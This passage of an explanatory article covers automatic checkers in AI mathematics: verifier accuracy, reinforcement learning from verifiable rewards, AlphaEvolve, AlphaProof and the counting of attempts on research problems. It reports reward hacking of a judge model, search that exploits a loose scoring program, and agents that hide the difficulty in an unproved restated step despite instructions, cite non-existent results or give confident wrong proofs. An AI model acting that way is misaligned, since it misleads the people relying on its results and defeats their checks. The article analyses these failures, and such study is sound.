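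How much a strong checker helps depends on the solver it is paired with and the difficulty of the problems. When GPT-4o checked answers to fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap in accuracy between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to filter out. A strong checker was most useful with weak or middling solvers on problems of medium difficulty. On very hard problems, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

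How much a checker helps with finding rare solutions depends on both error rates. Suppose it accepts a fraction a of the correct answers and a fraction b of the wrong ones. If a model's solve rate is p, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are:

(a / b) × p / (1 − p)

Acceptance by a judge model multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, where a is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Qwen2.5-72B accepts 32% of Llama's wrong answers, so a/b is about 3.1 on the generous assumption that it accepts every correct one. If half of Llama's answers to a problem are correct, 76% of the accepted ones will be. But if only one in a thousand is correct, only about three in a thousand of the accepted ones will be. For Qwen3-32B, a/b is only about 1.2.

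When only one answer in 1,000 is correct (p = 1/1,000), a checker must be about a thousand times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one for an accepted answer to have an even chance of being correct. A sound checker meets this standard because it never accepts a wrong answer (b = 0). Most of the models in these experiments fall far short of it, so their judgement is useful mainly on problems they already solve fairly often.

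Song and colleagues found that keeping only the answers that passed several kinds of check usually worked better than using one kind. Combining checkers helps less when they miss the same mistakes, and nearly all the checkers that Zhou and colleagues tested had trouble spotting the mistakes of strong models.

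## Whether training on a checker's verdicts extends what a model can find

Developers also use a checker's verdicts to train the model, so that later attempts succeed more often. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model tries problems and gets a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. DeepSeek trained R1 this way. Researchers disagree about whether this training leads a model to solutions it could not have found before or only helps it find the same solutions in fewer attempts.

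### One training step

The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto standard. One step works like this:

1. The training program picks a problem and has the model attempt it several times, say eight.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is a program. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
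3. The training program computes an advantage for each attempt, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. The checker grades only the result, so every token of a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any in mistakes the model later corrected.

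If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At p = 0.001, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%, so it would take about 125 groups, on average, to get one useful one. At p = 0.5, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. The model therefore learns very little directly from the problems it finds hardest, though what it learns from other problems may carry over to them.

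### Base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. For mathematics, it tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME. Models got up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the AIME and usually up to 128 on the larger sets. The paper also tested programming and problems with pictures.

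The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the largest Qwen base model's solve rate with 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tracked the percentage of problems it solved:

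| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues infer that training sharpens abilities the base model already has. To see how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls, suppose the base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%, because 256 attempts now solve the second problem only 23% of the time.

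The lists of solved problems fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about fifty programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and the original model had solved all but one of those.

The team also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which the team takes as a sign that the base model could have written them. This evidence is weaker than the lists because it comes from only two problems, and because perplexity can be low even when a solution contains a few tokens that the base model would almost never choose. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution have a probability of 0.01 instead of being nearly certain, the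 perplexity rises by only 5%, but the chance of producing that solution falls by a factor of 10²⁰.

The pattern has small exceptions. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three produced models that solved more new problems than the base model at k = 256, by at most 0.6 points. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, a method called distillation, stayed well ahead of its base model as k grew.

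### Lucky answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that lucky guesses inflate base models' scores when the models get many attempts at each problem. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with reinforcement learning, and counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was right and a smaller DeepSeek model judged its reasoning correct.

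On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model then stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets the benefit of training was much less clear, and on Minerva there was none.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer. But the proof assumes that each group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones, so it doesn't cover problems that the model never solves.

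Lucky answers can't fully explain why base models overtake trained ones. Yue and colleagues found that this also happened in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. They also read the base model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They found the same for five of the six hardest AIME problems it solved. These samples are small, but people checked them, whereas Wen and colleagues relied mainly on a model's judgement and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

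Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't make its reasoning trustworthy either. 180 steps into their own training run, Wen and colleagues still found flawed reasoning behind a substantial share of the correct answers to easy problems. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that such rewards alone don't ensure that a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes down.

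### Longer training

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, claim that prolonged training can uncover strategies that a base model doesn't find even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had often stayed within one field, such as mathematics, and ended before the models explored much. ProRL's evidence of new abilities comes from tasks that the base model did badly on, notably two-dimensional letter puzzles. The team acknowledged that pass@k fell in some cases.

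NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps, ProRL's gains shrank and performance sometimes began to decline. The company's next method, BroRL, makes more attempts at each problem instead of adding steps, which addresses the shortage of useful groups. At p = 0.001, a group of 512 attempts contains a success 40% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a group of eight.

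### From no observed success to mastery

A cleaner test uses problems that the base model never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called DELTA for this purpose. Part of it comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a small programming language to describe the factories, so models could not have seen solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

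Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each, and GRPO with a reward only for complete solutions made no progress. The team then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Failed programs now got different rewards, so the model could learn from a group of attempts with no complete solution.

Partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. The team then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly. The final model solved all 100 test puzzles, which it had not trained on.

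This is the strongest evidence here that training can extend what a model finds. The base model's 128 failures don't prove that its solve rate was exactly zero. At the team's default settings, 450 steps involve about 350,000 attempts, so the model may have started from a very rare success. But the training raised a negligible solve rate to nearly 1, which ordinary GRPO never did. That makes a solution findable in practice, even if the base model could in principle have written it.

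On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial scores rose a little, but the model never produced a complete solution. The team also trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising skills separately, such as handling a moving box or gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined them in new ways, up from nearly none. It still solved almost no problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the motion repeat forever.

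### A few decisive tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised the score of Qwen3-4B's base model on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find where the gain came from, the researchers had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. They did this at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

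The base model can evidently write most of a good solution if something else makes a few key choices. But an early choice affects everything that follows, and inserting the tokens made the solutions nearly twice as long. So the result doesn't show that the base model would make those choices on its own often enough to be useful.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a more literal form of sharpening, a sampling method that favours solutions already likely under the base model. The method helped on easier mathematics but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. Training must therefore do more than raise the probability of solutions the base model was already likely to produce.

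The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, and scored nearly as well as the trained model with one attempt. So at least some of the coverage that trained models lose can be recovered with little loss of accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. On one of Yue and colleagues' test sets, the base Qwen2.5-7B model already solved 96% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, so training had almost no room to increase coverage. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that the base model never solved, then added partial credit to get training started. The training Yue and colleagues studied in mathematics rewarded only correct final answers, which gives a model no direct way to learn from problems it always fails.

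In Yue and colleagues' experiment, training for more steps on the same 2,000 problems lowered coverage. So if ProRL did extend what its model could find, longer training is not a sufficient explanation, and the variety or difficulty of its tasks probably mattered too. The findings also depend on how researchers mark answers. Wen and colleagues reversed the AIME result by counting only attempts whose reasoning passed a second check.

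I expect ordinary training on final answers mainly to make a model more reliable on problems it sometimes solves. To learn to solve problems it never solves, a model seems to need some way of getting to a first success. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle how much the far larger training runs at leading AI companies add.

### Getting to a first success

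Partial credit works only if the checker can rank failed attempts. Another remedy is to start with easier problems. Suppose a solution needs six steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.1, so its chance of finding the whole solution is one in a million. If practicing the steps separately raises each probability to 0.9, that chance becomes 53%. This assumes that someone can find problems that isolate each step and that the model can combine what it learns.

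Choosing suitable practice problems can be difficult. Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice at recognising colour patterns led to near mastery of the target puzzles, which also involve finding patterns, but practice at reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing their size did not. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, instead practises on variants of the problem it is trying to solve.

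A third remedy is to give the model part or all of a known solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that starts a model partway through a solution, so it has less left to find. In the paper's own method, the model first attempts each training problem 256 times to find the edge of its ability. A stronger model then writes solutions to about twenty problems near that edge, and the weaker model trains on those solutions before returning to ordinary GRPO. The team repeats this for three rounds, keeping enough solvable problems in the mix that some groups of attempts contain successes.

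Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, this raised average pass@256 on the AIME and an easier set by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model's solutions may account for much of the difference, since distillation also extended coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has a solution to an open problem to give the model, so this remedy can help there only if what the model learns from solved problems carries over.

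### Training a model to check

A model can also learn from its failed attempts by using them to practise checking. Even if every attempt at a problem is wrong, the model may judge some of them correctly and others incorrectly, so the training program can reward the correct judgements.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that training a model to produce better answers doesn't make it correspondingly better at checking them. But training a model only to check answers improved its own answers about as much as ordinary training did, and made its reasoning more efficient. Training on both tasks together improved both skills more than training on answers alone.

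This suggests that checking and finding share useful skills, though getting better at one doesn't always improve the other. It doesn't show that a model trained to check can solve problems it never solved before, since average accuracy can rise just because the model more often solves problems it already solved sometimes.

Where no automatic checker exists, a model's judgement can provide the reward, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with short stories. When a judge model scored stories against a fixed rubric (a list of criteria), the scores kept rising during training, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

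The alternative method uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare pairs of stories. It starts with one criterion, adds another every 100 steps, and gives the newest criterion half the total weight, so that the model being trained can't keep exploiting the same weaknesses. With GPT-5.2 as an outside judge, the trained model's stories beat the original model's about 75% of the time after 1,300 steps, compared with roughly 55–65% for training with a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

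### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to solve it. He called this the "verifier's law" and predicted that AI would solve every solvable task that is easy to check. His criteria for easy checking included quick, reliable verdicts and the ability to rank imperfect solutions.

The Manufactoria experiments show why ranking matters. The model learned nothing when the tests only passed or failed a whole program, but it began to learn when the same tests gave partial credit. On the harder family of problems, which had the same kind of tests, partial credit didn't lead the model to a single complete solution. Easy checking was therefore not enough for that model and training method. A larger model might succeed, and because Wei's prediction has no deadline, a failure like this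 can't refute it.

The story-writing results fit the weaker claim that better checking makes training easier. The judge was imperfect, but comparing pairs and changing the criteria kept it useful for longer. This is progress in producing work readers prefer, which is different from finding a rare solution that meets an exact condition.

Factoring is a harder case for the law. The usual check, dividing by the guess, is fast and sound but gives no useful partial credit. For 8,051, a guess of 82 is only one away from the factor 83, but the division leaves a remainder that doesn't show the guess was close. A model guessing the factors of a 600-digit product of two large primes would almost certainly fail every time, so the checker's verdicts would give it nothing to learn from.

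## How search systems with automatic checkers work

Many open problems in mathematics involve finding the largest, smallest or densest object of some kind. For these problems, a program can measure how good a candidate is, so a search can start from a poor candidate and improve it step by step. Checking a guessed factor of a number, by contrast, shows only whether the guess is right.

### Evolving programs

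*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a program that scores its output. One of the problems it worked on was finding large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. With two coordinates there are 9 possible points, and the largest cap set has 4 of them. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 possible points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

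The language model wrote a short function that ranks the points instead of listing them itself. A fixed program written by people then went through the ranking and added each point that didn't complete a line. The result is easy to check because there are only about seven million lines to test.

AlphaEvolve, the successor that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on entire files of code, while FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. According to Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, it needs thousands of samples from a language model where FunSearch needed millions, and it benefits from stronger models, which FunSearch did not. It works like this:

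1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and a scoring program that can run any candidate and give it a number.
2. AlphaEvolve keeps candidate programs and their scores in a database, and picks some of the better ones.
3. It puts these into a prompt, along with the description and any expert advice, and a language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the changed code and scores the result.
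5. Programs that score well go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

If only the top scorers survived, the database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. One is to keep several populations that evolve mostly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best of each length.

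When the goal is a graph or a set of points, searching among programs that generate it favours objects with short descriptions, a little like Levin's universal search. Georgiev, Terence Tao and their colleagues give the example of a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. There are 2^1225 graphs on 50 vertices, but the best one has a short description as code.

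Calling a language model is slow, so in search mode each program in the database is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick trials.

### One problem from start to result

One of the problems in the study asks how evenly one can spread the sum of two random numbers. Draw two numbers independently from the same distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and add them. The score is the highest point of the probability density of the sum, and lower is better. For a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval, this is:

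score(f) = max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)²

If f is constant, the sum is most likely to be near zero, and the score is 2. Now split the interval into two halves, keep the height of f at 10 on the left, and lower it on the right one unit at a time:

| Height on the right | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.000 | 1.994 | 1.975 | 1.938 | 1.875 | 1.778 | 2.041 |

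A program that keeps any change that lowers the score will reach a height of 5 without insight into the problem. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992. A checker that reported only whether a function beat that record would have rejected all seven functions, so the search could not have ranked a height of 5 above a height of 10.

With two steps, 1.778 is the best possible score, so further progress needs a richer representation. These are the scores of some better constructions:

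| Construction | Score |
|---|---|
| Best function with two steps | 1.778 |
| f(x) = 1/√(2x + 1/2), once conjectured to be the best possible | 1.5708 |
| Record before AlphaEvolve, from a computer search over step functions | 1.50992 |
| Three functions found by AlphaEvolve | 1.5053, 1.5040, 1.5032 |

Ten steps are enough to beat 1.5708. Nobody knows the best possible score, but mathematicians have proved that it is at least 1.28. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 after the team told it about an earlier method for choosing which way to change a function. Beating the old record took a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model. Damek Davis later tried a range of other optimisation methods but could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result.

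Some questions have no natural score, so people have to invent one. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592. To test whether 593 would fit, researchers had AlphaEvolve place 593 spheres, allowing overlaps, and used the total overlap as a penalty. For example, two spheres of radius 1 with centres 1.9 apart instead of 2 add 0.1 to the penalty. A penalty of zero would mean that all the spheres fit. AlphaEvolve got the penalty low enough (below about 10⁻²⁰) that researchers could prove with a short mathematical argument that a nearby arrangement has no overlaps, so the record is now 593.

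### What happened on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. The team reported every problem it tried, including the failures and the problems it tried only briefly.

The improvements vary a lot in size. On an Erdős problem about overlapping functions, AlphaEvolve lowered a bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. On a relative of the problem above, where higher scores are better and the limit is 1, it first raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the score. When the team ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also found gradient-based methods and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps.

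AlphaEvolve had more trouble finding rules that work at every size. In one problem, the goal is to overlap n thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. For particular values of n, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by Keich within an hour or two. When the team asked for a single readable rule for all n, its rules did worse than Keich's as n grew. It matched Keich's only after the team suggested his construction as a starting point.

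The AlphaEvolve team says the system sometimes struggles without a smooth score to guide its search, and is probably the wrong tool for a problem that needs a deep new idea. It does best where the necessary ideas are already standard but nobody has had the time to find the right combination. Finding that combination still counts as finding a solution, and there may be a great many such problems, but success on them is little evidence about problems that remain unsolved for lack of an idea.

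### Loose checkers

A search that keeps whatever scores highest also keeps any candidate that the scoring program overrates. On the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with wildly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in those estimates. For example, a program that estimates an integral from a function's values at 1,000 points would miss any spike between two of them.

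Similar loopholes appeared when the scoring program tested a condition at only finitely many points when it has to hold everywhere, or when it relied on a cheap language model's judgement. One remedy is to use step functions of fixed width, as in the example above, so that the integrals reduce to sums a computer can calculate directly and no spike can fall between the sample points. The team noticed the problem because the scores were impossible. A smaller error could pass for a new record, so the final object needs a separate check, with exact arithmetic or a proof.

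### Proof search in AlphaProof

A good score on many cases doesn't prove a general formula. AlphaEvolve worked on a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, and in three dimensions it found a construction that seemed to work for infinitely many primes. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof in ordinary language, and AlphaProof turned it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so mathematicians checked it by hand.

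AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, described in Nature, builds proofs one step at a time. At each point Lean displays a state, which lists the known facts and the goals that remain. A tactic is an instruction that changes the state. The theorem used earlier to introduce Lean, that "r and s" implies "s and r", takes four tactics:

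1. Assume "r and s". The goal is now "s and r".
2. Split the goal into two goals, s and r.
3. Prove s from the second half of the assumption.
4. Prove r from the first half.

Lean checks whether a tactic is legal and whether the proof is finished, but it doesn't measure how close an unfinished proof is to success. AlphaProof estimates this with a neural network of 3 billion parameters. The network reads a proof state, suggests tactics, and predicts how many more tactics the longest branch of the proof needs. In the example, the correct prediction at the start is three, because the last two tactics are on separate branches. The prediction gives the search a graded score, but it is only an estimate based on earlier proofs.

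The search builds a tree of states. It repeatedly moves down the tree towards a state that looks promising or that it has seldom visited, tries new tactics there, and updates its estimates. When a tactic splits a goal in two, the proof needs both halves, so the search prioritises the one that looks harder, because work on the easier half would be wasted if the harder one proved impossible.

The team first trained the network on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. A Gemini model then translated roughly a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, often several versions of the same problem. Even a mistranslated statement is useful for practice, since AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI), and the translation took another 100,000.

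For theorems that AlphaProof can't prove by tree search alone, a Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof trains on these, together with the original, until it proves the original or runs out of time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two sets, with the average computing time per problem:

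| Method | Computing time | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Going from the first row to the last multiplies the computing time by 360,000 but only roughly doubles the number of problems solved, though the extra problems are presumably the harder ones. The gains were also uneven. With the most training, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

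At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry and missed the two combinatorics problems. Each solution took two or three days of training on variants of the problem. People had translated the problems into Lean. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

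This design is hard to reproduce without a large company's resources. *NanoProof* (2026) is an open system that follows the same search algorithm, but its developers lacked the means to use the algorithm fully, and the system isn't yet strong enough for Olympiad or Putnam problems.

### Agents that write, check and revise

Many 2026 systems instead put a general-purpose language model in a loop. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, writes a proof in ordinary language, looks for errors, corrects them and repeats. It also searches the web to verify theorems and avoid making up results, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Larger systems divide the work further. In Danus, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares to a research group, many agents share a network of facts that have passed a check.

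The checker is a language model, which is the weak point. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two outputs by Aletheia for the same problem from First Proof, a set of research questions. One was valid, but the other had a fatal error about multiplicity, so well hidden that GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating exactly what was wrong. An unguided checking agent was also likely to reject the proof for the wrong reason, by objecting to an assumption that specialists accept by convention.

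*QED* (2026) keeps the prover and the checker separate, because a checker that shares the prover's context may repeat its circular reasoning. In tests on 18 research projects, the checker accepted 17 of 214 proposed proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. With only 17 cases, though, the true share of bad proofs among those it accepts could be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

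Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician lets a mathematician work alongside its agents and redirect them. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a record at the time, and helped researchers solve open problems and find papers they had overlooked.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean as its checker. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the system's costs and failures. In the basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently on a Lean file that states the theorem but lacks a proof. Each copy edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and edits again. At the end of each session, it records its findings, and the next session starts from them.

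The full version can also call AlphaProof to fill gaps, and its agents share a database of unfinished proofs, as in AlphaEvolve. Evolution needs a graded score and Lean doesn't supply one, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks seven unfinished proofs at a time by how clear, plausible and original they are. The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and rescales them to a number q between 0 and 1. It then works next on the proof with the highest value of:

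q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

Here v is the number of times the system has already picked this proof, and V is the total number of picks among the leading proofs. If V is 100, a proof with q = 0.9 that has been picked 19 times scores 1.0, while one with q = 0.5 that has been picked once scores 1.5. The system picks the lower-rated proof next because it has tried it so few times.

The team ran the full version on 353 open problems associated with Erdős, with up to 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per solution, not counting the cost of the other 344 attempts. The basic version then solved all nine too. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic version with smaller Gemini models. The strength of the language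 model therefore seems to have mattered more than the elaborate search around it. But the team compared the versions only on problems that the full version had already solved, so the comparison can't show whether the basic version would have solved any of the rest.

The failed attempts also show that a score invented to rate unfinished proofs can mislead. In many of the highest-rated proofs, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing this even when told not to. Others relied on supposedly known results that don't exist. Lean would never have accepted any of these proofs as finished, despite their high ratings.

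### What people contributed

Georgiev and colleagues report comparisons that isolate the effect of human advice. In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. On its own, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better). When the team showed it code for a classical construction by Singer, it reached 2.6390. On another problem, it found much smaller sets as soon as the team told it that a certain size was possible, without explaining how to achieve it. In general, AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the problem used it than when someone else did.

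Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores led to valid solutions. The difference may be that a first version of a score is quick to write but can take a long time to get right. Once the problem and the score are in place, the choice of search system may matter less. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

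AlphaProof Nexus requires less human work on each problem. For the Erdős problems, its input was an existing Lean statement from a public collection, so nobody had to design a score for each one. People still had to check that each statement matched the intended problem. In two cases, the agent proved a version that used the wrong notion of density, and later solved the corrected version.

The team and the agent shared the work more evenly on a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem asks whether two families of functions on a group are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, and the agent couldn't immediately solve that version. A numerical search then found a possible counterexample. The team wrote a formal statement in Lean that it was a counterexample, and the agent proved the statement.

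## Counted attempts on research problems

AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, a result that is much more informative because its developers also reported the 344 failures. Companies usually announce only their successes. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) noted on his blog that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The announcement is therefore compatible with very different success rates and costs. If OpenAI tried 20 problems at $2,000 each, it solved half of them for $4,000 per solution. If it tried 2,000, it solved 0.5% of them for $400,000 per solution.

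Measuring a success rate requires fixing the list of problems before the attempts begin, setting a budget for each attempt and reporting every failure. Otherwise, testers can quietly drop the problems that went badly or keep trying until something works. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and add that outsiders often can't tell how much mathematicians helped or how much of a solution was already in print. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) turns the claim that AI can do research mathematics into a template, in which anyone making the claim has to fill in the cost, the human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the results.

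The number of problems solved depends on what counts as a problem. AlphaProof Nexus proved nine statements, which belong to seven numbered Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. Most were lemmas, minor theorems used to prove a larger one. According to the paper, the mathematicians had already solved each question, in about five pages or less, but had not put the answers online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later. Each question therefore had a known, reachable solution that in principle no model could have memorised.

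The organisers missed two leaks. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed, and that an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of a proof of the first. The models the organisers tested still couldn't fill the gaps in that sketch.

Anyone could take part, and nobody graded the answers officially. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives this informal tally:

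| Who tried | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Organisers, with public models | 2 |
| All efforts with public models together | 3 |
| OpenAI, with an internal model | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, with Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |
| Everyone together | about 8, some perhaps only partially |

These results don't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company was still training its model that week, staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, and for some problems people picked the best of several attempts. Google's team said that nobody intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers could not confirm this.

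People had to find the wrong proofs by reading them. In the organisers' own tests, the models produced confident proofs of all ten statements, and eight were wrong. OpenAI at first believed six of its proofs were probably correct, but changed its mind about the one for problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. According to Scientific American, models overstate a published result they cite, or make a crucial mistake that is hard to spot in a tedious calculation.

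### Later rounds with referees

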